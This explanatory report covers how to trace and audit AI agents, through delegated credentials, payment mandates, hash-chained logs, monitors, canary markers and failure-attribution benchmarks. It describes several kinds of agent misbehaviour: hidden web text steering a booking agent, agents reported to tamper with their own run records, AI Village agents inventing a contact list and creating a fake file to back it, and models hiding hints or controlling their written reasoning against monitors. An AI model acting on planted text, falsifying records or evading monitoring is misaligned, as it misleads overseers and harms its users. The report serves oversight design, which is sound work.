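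Eichholtzer recommends that agents receive their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login. But according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys and the rest let them inherit human credentials. Some companies sell vaults that store a credential and give the agent only a reference to it. The vault can make the request itself or issue a short-lived, single-use token. This makes the credential harder to steal, but if the vault logs in as the user, the service still cannot distinguish the user from the agent.

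Records can also identify the agent but omit the authority it was granted. Suppose the hotel's record of a cancelled reservation gives the booking agent's identifier and lists the reason as "the agent decided". An investigator would know which agent cancelled the room but not whether Nadia had authorised cancellations, or whether the instruction came from her, the travel agent or someone else. Such gaps can occur under the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted way to connect agents to tools. Otsuka and colleagues note that its requests to tools carry no verifiable reference to the consent or chain of grants behind them.

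A correct record of the principal may not be enough when an agent serves a group. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who are not allowed to see them. OAuth was designed for software that acts for one person, and there is no standard way to limit the agent to information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

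### Payment mandates

Payment companies have worked out delegation in more detail. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google developed, uses two signed mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds an account of what the user sees. If Nadia used a single agent to reserve her room and did not want to be present for the purchase, it would work roughly as follows:

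1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants. She approves this on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary predictable code and not on a language model, and confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint.
2. Her approval creates an open Checkout Mandate, which contains her conditions for the room, and an open Payment Mandate, which contains her budget and permitted means of payment. Both include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
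3. The agent finds a room. The hotel signs an exact description of the purchase, including the price.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key. A hash ties both to the hotel's description, so any later change of room or price is detectable.
5. The hotel checks the purchase against Nadia's conditions, and the company that provides her payment credentials checks the payment against her budget. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

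If Nadia is present, she sees the final purchase and approves the closed mandates herself. To prevent several purchases under one grant, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a cautious payment provider would keep its own count of purchases under each grant.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), developed with Google, specifies the evidence in three layers. A provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links Nadia to her card and to a key on her device. She uses that key to sign a mandate, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, that contains her limits and the agent's public key. The agent then signs the final purchase in two parts, valid for about five minutes. The payment network receives the payment details and the merchant receives the contents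 of the order, so neither sees more than it needs. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, says AP2 defines and communicates what a user has authorised, and Verifiable Intent provides the means to prove it.

Neither design covers the chain in Nadia's original example. AP2's current version leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, and Mastercard's chain runs from the credential provider to the user to one agent. If Nadia's mandate contains only the travel agent's key, a purchase that the booking agent signs with a different key will fail the check.

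Both specifications are at an early stage. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent is a draft at version 0.1. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google and Mastercard had contributed them to its standards work, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, had already announced that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its system for purchases by agents. Also in April, Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

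Public services are further behind. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, launched a group on identity and trust for agents. In November, the group was still asking governments for examples of how they might use agents. Its reports will go to other bodies that can turn them into standards.

### Valid authority, unintended act

Suppose the booking agent opens a review page while comparing hotels. Someone has hidden text on the page telling AI agents that only the premium, non-refundable rate guarantees a room. The agent books that rate for $495. The hotel, the dates and the price are all within its authority, and every signature is valid. Nadia did not want this room, and neither agent's operator intended to book it for her.

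An accidental misreading can have the same result. If Nadia writes "9/3" for 9 March, an agent might book 3 September. Under AP2, the agent repeats the request back to her, so she can catch the error, but this step cannot protect her from text the agent reads later. The hotel can also require her to confirm the purchase, though it has little reason to when the order looks clear.

*Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), an individual IETF draft, traces the problem to OAuth's assumption that an application faithfully represents what its user wants. The draft proposes a checksum of each agent's instructions, tools and configuration, which could reveal tampering with the booking agent's own instructions. A sentence on a web page doesn't change the agent's instructions, tools or configuration, so the checksum would still match.

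Another draft, *AIP* (2026), explicitly leaves planted instructions out of scope. It offers a way to revoke the access of a hijacked agent and any agents below it in the chain. This could prevent further purchases, but the first might go through in seconds.

The chain of grants would still help Nadia and the hotel settle some of the facts. As long as nobody has stolen a key, it shows that Nadia approved certain limits, that a particular agent made the purchase, and that the purchase met every condition the software checked. It also shows what the hotel offered and at what price. Investigators can then rule out a forged mandate or an overspent budget and focus on why the agent chose that rate.

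The chain cannot establish what Nadia meant. AP2's documentation says that proof of intent directly addresses the risk of agent error, but this is true only of errors that violate an encoded condition. In Mastercard's design, software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only. Unless the mandate lists the exact item, an agent could buy shoes in the wrong size and still pass the checks. An IETF draft on environment state adds that these limits do not tie a purchase to the conditions at the time. If the organisers cancel the conference, Nadia's mandate remains valid until it expires or she withdraws it.

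The signatures would look the same if Nadia had wanted the premium room and later regretted it. When she asks for a refund, the hotel cannot tell from the mandates alone whether someone manipulated her agent, the agent misunderstood her, or she changed her mind. The mandates also do not specify who should bear the cost.

One response is to encode more of what the person wants. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) tested a system that checks rules before, during and after each action on a simulated purchasing task. No action violated a hard limit when the rules were exact, but violations returned as the checks became less reliable. Besanson also warns that if the rules omit a kind of harm, the system will be "auditable against the wrong specification". Nadia's mandate did not exclude non-refundable rates, so even perfect enforcement would have allowed the booking.

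Another response is to ask Nadia for approval more often. An existing OpenID standard lets an agent send a request to her phone and continue other work while it waits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. In its example, an advertising agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds of one instruction. The paper suggests allowing routine actions automatically and asking only about unusual ones. A hotel room within budget would probably count as routine.

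*SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), also an IETF draft, would have each agent sign hashes of what it received and what it produced. An operator whose agent passed a harmful instruction to another agent could not later deny that its agent had sent it. In Nadia's case, the hashes could help show that the advice about premium rates entered the chain through the review page. But investigators can only check a hash against text that someone has kept, so they would also need a copy of the page as the agent saw it.

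## Activity logs: what is recorded and who can read it

Whether Nadia gets a refund for the $495 room may depend on what the booking agent read before it chose the rate. Her signed grants do not contain that information, so someone has to have kept a log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for audit trails, counts every separate step as an action to record, including calls to tools, decisions at approval points, requests that another agent take over, and changes to outside things such as files. It treats the sequence of steps as the unit of harm, so each entry also has to identify the action that led to it. An entry for Nadia's room might contain the following:

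| Part of the entry | Example | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The copy of the booking agent that served her | The booking agent's operator |
| Principal | Nadia | Both agents' operators, and the hotel if the token names her |
| Authority | One room, up to $500 | The operators, and any service that checked the grant |
| Input | The review page with the hidden text | The operator, and the vendor if it keeps inputs |
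| Tool call | A request to reserve the premium room | The operator, the hotel, and any platform that carried the request |
| Result | A confirmation for $495 | The operator and the hotel |
| Time | 14:02:07 | Everyone, each by their own clock |
| Parent action | The travel agent's request for a hotel | The operators of the two agents |

Logs can also include details that help explain an action. Besanson wants an auditor to be able to tell which rules applied to each action, where the system checked them, what the check found and what happened next. Reid and colleagues suggest logging what an agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. If Nadia's request for a refundable room got lost between the two agents, such an entry could show where.

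None of the companies involved holds the whole record. Chan and colleagues expect the agent operator's logs to show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's logs to show what the tool did. The model vendor may have no logs at all, because some business customers pay for model access without logging. In early 2024, one such Google service kept logs for 72 hours. If Nadia complained a week after the booking, a vendor on those terms would no longer have the logs, and investigators would have to match up whatever the other companies had kept.

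More detailed logs are more useful, but also more intrusive. If agents handle someone's travel, money and correspondence, the logs describe much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how much detail a reader sees and how many records they can open. A researcher might receive only summary statistics, while an investigator who shows a compelling need could see one identified user's log. Chan and colleagues note that the US futures regulator already collects identifying information about traders above a certain volume, so it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

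### Detecting an altered entry

A log is complete if it includes every action that matters, unaltered if nobody has changed it since it was written, and understood if its readers can work out what happened. Tamper evidence makes later changes detectable, but it does not make a log complete or understood.

The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and the software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

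`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the new entry, `h_{i-1}` is the previous hash, `||` joins the two, and `H` is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256. To show the mechanism, this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Hash when written | Hash if someone changes $495 to $395 |
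|---|---|---|
| Flight deposit, $120 | 120 | 120 |
| Hotel, $495 | 335 | 235 |
| Airport transfer, $60 | 405 | 705 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain after the change gets 235 where the log contains 335. If the forger overwrites that hash too, the next one no longer matches. With the toy function, a forger could easily find another entry that produces the original hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

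*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, also numbers its entries, so its software can distinguish a missing entry from a changed one. It can delete old contents without breaking the chain because the hashes cover short digests of the contents. An operator can therefore erase personal data and still prove that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry, recompute every hash after it and produce a consistent chain. To guard against this, the operator can regularly deposit the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control, so that a rewritten chain would fail to match the deposited hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such an outside copy, readers still have to trust the operator.

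The agent itself may also interfere with its logs. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is a reason to store logs where the agent has no write permission.

#### Proving that an entry is in the log

If the hotel wants to prove only that one booking is in a log of a million entries, a Merkle tree is faster to check than a hash chain. Suppose the log has eight entries. The software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root, which the operator publishes. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and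 compares the final hash with the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up about 640 bytes. The hotel cannot read other customers' bookings from them.

This technology is mature. *Right to History* (2026), which applies it to agents' actions, notes that similar public logs already record billions of certificates that browsers use to check websites. Those logs can also prove that a newer version extends an older one, which helps expose an operator that shows different histories to different people.

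### Omissions and false entries

Suppose the travel company gives an auditor a log containing one hotel booking. The agent may have made only that booking, or it may have made forty, of which the company recorded only the first. The company's entries, signatures and deposited hashes would be identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot use them to tell which happened, but the hotel's records could show it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this point. It also explains that a single authenticated action, together with a complete list of grants, can show that an agent exceeded its authority, while showing that it never did so requires independent records that would have captured any violation.

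In an experiment reported in the same paper, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own harness. The hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The test was small and the researchers planted the faults, but the result fits the argument. Outside logs can also have gaps. A log of network traffic, for example, will miss anything the agent does without using the network.

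Entries can also be false from the moment an agent writes them. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. As Reid and colleagues recount, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A hash chain would have preserved the record of the file's creation, but a note of who created the file, and from what source, would have been more useful.

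### How much people can read

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Reviewing every action would take about 8,300 hours a day, which would require more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Some reviews could take longer than 30 seconds, such as working out why an agent cancelled a reservation.

The company could instead read a random sample. Reviewing one action in a thousand would take one person about a day. If 10,000 of the million actions were faulty, the sample would contain about ten of them, enough to reveal a problem. If only ten were harmful, the chance of finding even one would be about 1 per cent. Sampling therefore works much better for measuring common faults than for finding rare harmful actions. Sampling whole tasks also helps, because an action can look harmless when separated from the steps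 around it.

Reid and colleagues would have people review only actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, and would limit each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system would slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This protects the quality of review but gives up some of the speed the company wanted from agents.

### Automated monitors

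Another AI model could read the logs instead, but even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,080 alerts a day, of which one in 126 is real. Checking them at 30 seconds each takes 84 hours, which is work for ten or eleven reviewers rather than 1,000. Those reviewers will not see the 20 harmful actions the monitor missed.

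More information does not always make a monitor more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had one OpenAI model check logs of another in a simulated security exercise. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the logs that contained a violation, and 51 per cent when it also received the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the drop in accuracy or publish the number of logs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor, but in other experiments reading the reasoning helped to catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

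AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A second monitor therefore adds less protection than it would if its errors were independent.

Operators can estimate how many violations a monitor misses by testing it on ones that people have identified, but the monitor may still overlook unfamiliar kinds. AISI tested its monitor for cheating by models this way, and still describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

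### Whether overseers keep their skills

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that even if the monitors work well and pass only the difficult cases to people, those people may no longer be able to judge them. The argument starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene.

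Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who are tired of constant approval requests look for shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As people delegate more of the work, they lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, and newcomers may never acquire them. Developers may then train agents on users' approvals, which could reward confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

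Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better explanations and richer audit logs would solve the problem. They agree that these tools are necessary, but reply that people need the same weakened abilities to use them, and that no log can relieve the fatigue of a long session. Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds.

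The evidence for the whole chain is incomplete. Researchers have studied complacency among supervisors of automated systems for decades, but some of the evidence about AI agents comes from users' own accounts. The idea that careless approvals may feed back into training is an inference and has not been measured in this work. The argument also mainly concerns users who approve actions while an agent works. Auditors who read logs afterwards have more time, but they also need to know the work well enough to recognise an error.

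Some of the proposed remedies would also provide better evidence about human review. An organisation can plant known errors among an agent's outputs and count how many its reviewers catch. It can also track whether they approve complex actions as quickly as simple ones. Staff can preserve their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. The organisation can also keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

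### When the record stops being readable

Even a complete log may be hard for an attentive expert to understand. When several agents share a task, each holds part of the plan, and no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents hand over work in a fixed, human-readable format that states the task, sender, receiver and relevant context. Organisations can then test whether the logs are understandable by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished tasks from them.

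The language agents use with each other may also change. Today they write in ordinary language largely because their models learned from human text. Reid and colleagues warn that further training for speed or performance could favour messages that are efficient for agents but hard for people to understand. Using a monitor's scores to train agents could make this worse by rewarding messages that merely look acceptable, so Reid and colleagues advise keeping those scores out of training.

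Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what is known as a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this text as a promising but fragile opportunity for oversight. The text is not a full account of a model's reasoning. In a 2025 experiment described by Exame, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Later research found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it, so those figures may understate how much the text reveals.

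In December 2026, AISI reported that the text models write as they work was becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One measure was the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out its work. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

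Recent models were also better at controlling the content of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

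According to the Russian business publication Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, and that cost matters to a company that handles millions of requests. In some trials in a newer OpenAI study, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, which is somewhat reassuring.

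A log of actions keeps much of its value even if the agent's reasoning is no longer available. The hotel could still tell which agent booked Nadia's room, when it did so, and which page it had read first. But it would be harder to find out whether the hidden text led the agent to choose the premium rate.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the companies responsible monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, which uses the system in its professional activities. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law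 provides otherwise, but the duty applies only to logs they control. A company whose supplier runs the agent and stores all its logs may therefore have few logs that it is required to keep.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

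The three articles do not cover AI agents generally, because they apply based on what a system is for, not on whether it acts autonomously. According to National Law Review, the stand-alone category includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall within it, but Nadia's travel agent would not. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 also leaves the exact contents of the log open and does not specifically require a delegation chain, a link to the parent action or a hash chain. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, requires logs of the full chain of an agent's actions, but only from companies that seek certification.

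The six-month minimum may be too short for harms that emerge slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks an agent to find and hire the people who will contribute most over the long term. Bias in the agent's choices might become visible only after years of hiring, or only when someone compares many companies. By then, a company that kept its logs for just six months would have deleted the records of the earliest decisions.

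## Attribution: from an observed action to an owner and a cause

A company tells its AI agent to reduce subscription cancellations. The agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work, so it sends more of them until they amount to harassment. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses this as an example of harm that the operator did not intend. Suppose a recipient, Tom, complains and asks who did this. He could be asking about the session, the account, the responsible party or the cause.

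The session is the stretch of model calls that produced the messages, and a vendor that finds it can stop it. The account is the customer record the vendor billed for those calls. The responsible party is the person or organisation accountable for the agent, who may not be the account holder. For example, the account may belong to a supplier that runs agents for hundreds of shops, or to someone whose login a thief is using. The cause is what explains the agent's behaviour, such as a badly chosen goal or a fault in its software.

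An investigator can establish who owns an agent without establishing what caused its action, or the reverse. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction an attacker planted on a web page and starts sending the attacker private data. The operator, as the account holder, is responsible for the session, but the attacker is the immediate cause of the leak. Suspending the account would stop the leak but leave the attacker free to plant the same instruction elsewhere.

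### Why the evidence is split

Tom has the messages, the times they arrived and the address they came from, but he cannot tell from these which vendor hosts the model or which account is paying for it. The vendor's log links every model call to an account, but does not show what the agent then did with the output. If Tom reports that an agent harassed him on Tuesday, the vendor has no efficient way to find the right session among all those it was running. Hugging Face and OpenAI had the same problem in July 2026 until they connected their investigations.

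Human attackers are also hard to trace. Investigators combine platform records, network logs, payment trails and court orders, and Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents. They object that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, which will be too slow if agents cause many more incidents. They support this with an analogy to software vulnerabilities. Reports of these rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and the US agency that catalogues them fell further behind even as it processed more than ever. Nobody has yet counted agent incidents in the same way.

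Tom could avoid much of this if the agent carried the kind of ID that Chan and colleagues propose. Chocron and colleagues offer a method for tracing agents without IDs, so tracing depends less on the assumption that agents carry them.

### Planting a marker for the vendor to find

The method uses what security researchers call a canary, a distinctive piece of content that someone plants in order to recognise it later. It works as follows:

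1. Tom reports the messages to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority picks several markers at random, keeps its choice secret, and works them into something the agent will read, such as a reply from Tom.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the reply. It adds a margin on either side, to allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. It sends the markers and the time window to every participating vendor, since it does not know which one hosts the model.
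4. Each vendor searches the inputs of the sessions that were active in that window, and ranks those that contain enough of the markers.
5. The vendor reviews the ranked sessions. It can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or suspend it, or pass the candidates to the authority for further investigation.

The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority does not see other customers' conversations. The search works only if the vendor has kept the inputs, and some business customers pay it not to. The authority must also get the markers to the agent. If the agent only sends messages and never reads replies, the authority must predict which website or person it will approach next and leave the markers there. A wrong guess produces no match, so it delays the investigation but does not incriminate anyone.

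#### Exact text

The simplest marker is an unusual string such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. The vendor searches its logs for that string, and a match is almost certainly correct because six random letters and digits have more than two billion possible combinations. If 100,000 conversations each contained such a code, the chance that any matched Tom's by accident would be about 1 in 20,000.

When the operator was not trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had placed in a conversation or in a server's response. A victim may not need to plant a code, because any long enough passage the agent has already read will work if no other session in the window contains it. Tom, for example, could submit one of his earlier replies.

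A marker that relies on exact text fails when ordinary software changes the text before the model receives it. Speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, and a long conversation may reach the model only as a summary. In a test on web pages, a language model first extracted the content that the agent would read. Each of the visible markers for which the paper gives results still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

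#### Meaning and style

Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the layout of a web page. Each marker is common, so only the combination is informative. The vendor uses a small classifier to estimate which markers a session contains, and reports a match if it finds enough of them.

For conversations, the researchers had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges about everyday requests. They drew five markers from a list of 30 writing patterns, and another model rewrote one of the user's turns to fit each marker. For web pages, they altered 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unaltered ones. For hacking, they built 15 practice websites with deliberate weaknesses, had an agent attack them, and put the markers in the pages it read. With five markers and no attempt at evasion, the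 results were:

| Setting | Markers required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |

The conversation figures are based on about 180,000 unmarked examples, but all of them were synthetic, and real customers may write less predictably. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text. The researchers did not test examples of equal length, so the extra length may explain some of the apparent success.

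### How many innocent matches

As with automated monitors, even a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent produces mostly false matches when the vendor is looking for one conversation among many. If 100,000 conversations were active in the window, the search would return about 1,500 innocent ones, plus the one Tom complained about if the classifier recognised it.

These matches arise because ordinary people's writing also contains the markers. If each marker occurred by chance in 12 per cent of conversations, independently of the others, about 1.4 per cent of conversations would contain at least three of any given five.

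The authority and the vendor can reduce false matches by planting more markers and requiring more of them for a match. With nine markers in a conversation and six required, the false-match rate fell to 0.20 per cent. The search would then return about 200 innocent conversations, but it would find the right one only 79 per cent of the time. A shorter window would also reduce the number of innocent conversations returned. If only 5,000 conversations were active, the stricter setting would return about ten innocent ones, few enough for a person to read.

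The authority could also send the agent a second set of markers later in the same conversation. If chance matches were independent, fewer than one innocent conversation in 100,000 would match both times under the stricter setting, and the right conversation would match both times in about 62 per cent of cases. Chance matches probably aren't fully independent, since a person whose style fits one set of markers may fit another. Looking for accounts that match repeatedly wouldn't be safe either, because a business that ran 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations would have about 20 innocent matches in every search.

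Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, and compare it to alerts from an intrusion-detection system. They want vendors to set the threshold according to how much a false match would harm the person concerned. Asking an account holder to check a misbehaving agent requires much less certainty than giving their name to the police.

A determined operator can weaken the method. It does not cover operators who run a model on their own machines, because no vendor has a log to search.

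Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the account belongs to a supplier that serves hundreds of shops, the supplier's own records have to show which shop's agent wrote to Tom. If a thief opened the account with a stolen card, the vendor can close it without anyone learning who the thief is.

### Which agent made the mistake

Even if the vendor has found the account and the company that holds it has every log, the company still has to find out what went wrong, which is harder when several agents shared the work. Researchers call this task failure attribution and mostly study it as a way to repair systems.

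Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer a question. Some come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs run up to 130 steps. The rest come from teams that software assembled, whose logs have at most ten steps. Three experts spent 84 hours between them deciding which agent and which step had caused each failure. Before discussing their answers, they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them.

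The benchmark counts a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let `τ` be the log of a run, and let `Z(τ)` be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let `τ^(i,t)` be the same run with agent `i`'s action at step `t` corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. Then:

`Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0`

A mistake is decisive when `Δ(i,t)` is 1. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the benchmark attributes the failure to the earliest one. The experts applied this test by reading and judgement, without rerunning the systems with the mistakes corrected.

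Zhang and colleagues then gave language models the same task as the experts. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, against about 21 per cent for random guessing. Models were much worse at finding the right step. The best method, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake, found it in 14.2 per cent of cases, barely better than the 12 per cent expected from guessing. In the longest logs, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

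A model can also blame the right agent for the wrong reason. When *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) repeated the whole-log method on the Magentic-One failures, the model named the right agent 59.8 per cent of the time but the right step only 6.9 per cent. A developer who relied on these answers would often pick the right agent to change but make the wrong change.

#### Progress in 2026

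Newer methods first work out how information moved between the agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces backwards from the point where the failure became visible, through the steps that fed into it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model then judges which of them, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

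*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) adds a check on how each agent used what it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passes into the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program would show where the information came from, but the agent made the mistake when it read the program's output.

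The comparison below shows the best results on Who&When from these October 2026 papers alongside the original results. In both years, the models were not given the correct answer to the question.

| Part of the benchmark | Right agent, 2025 | Right agent, 2026 | Right step, 2025 | Right step, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 53.4% | 74.1% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Automatically assembled teams | 51.1% | 66.7% | 16.6% | 54.0% |

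Much of this progress seems to come from the methods, since Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five recent models directly, and none found the right step in more than 12.1 per cent of the Magentic-One failures. None of the five came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest current models may do better.

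Scores are higher on some other tests. *ASCon* (2026), a model trained to attribute failures, identified the right agent in 81.6 per cent of cases and the right step in 63.9 per cent on its main test set. Guo and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.9 per cent of one group of failures from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. Each failure therefore has a single known cause, which real failures may not have. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in this benchmark that can help a simple program match or beat a language model without comparing steps. Guo and colleagues removed the data fields that revealed the inserted step, but subtler cues may remain.

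Better logs also help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete records, including everything each agent had received. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, a model identified the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the model rerun parts of the task to check its answers raised accuracy on the step to 33.3 per cent. Su and colleagues later reached 70.8 per cent for the agent on the same benchmark by developing a small model and its harness together.

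These tools are useful for deciding where to look first. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 in total for the 1,228 failures they examined. Zhang and colleagues found that even their early methods could pick out the agent that failed most often across many runs, which is often what a developer needs to know. A tool that names the wrong agent in a quarter of cases is much less suitable for deciding who should pay for a single failure. The tests were also easier than many real investigations, because one research team held the whole log and the agents took turns, whereas agents at different companies act at the same time and leave their records in different places.

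### When two harmless actions cause harm together

Nadia's flight to Lisbon lands at six in the evening, and her hotel has a reception that never closes. On the same afternoon, two agents from different companies each find her a saving. The flight agent moves her to a plane that lands at eleven at night. The hotel agent moves her to a cheaper guesthouse whose reception closes at ten. Both changes are within the limits she set, and either would have been fine without the other:

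| | Original hotel | Guesthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Original flight | She checks in | She checks in |
| Later flight | She checks in | Nobody is there to let her in |

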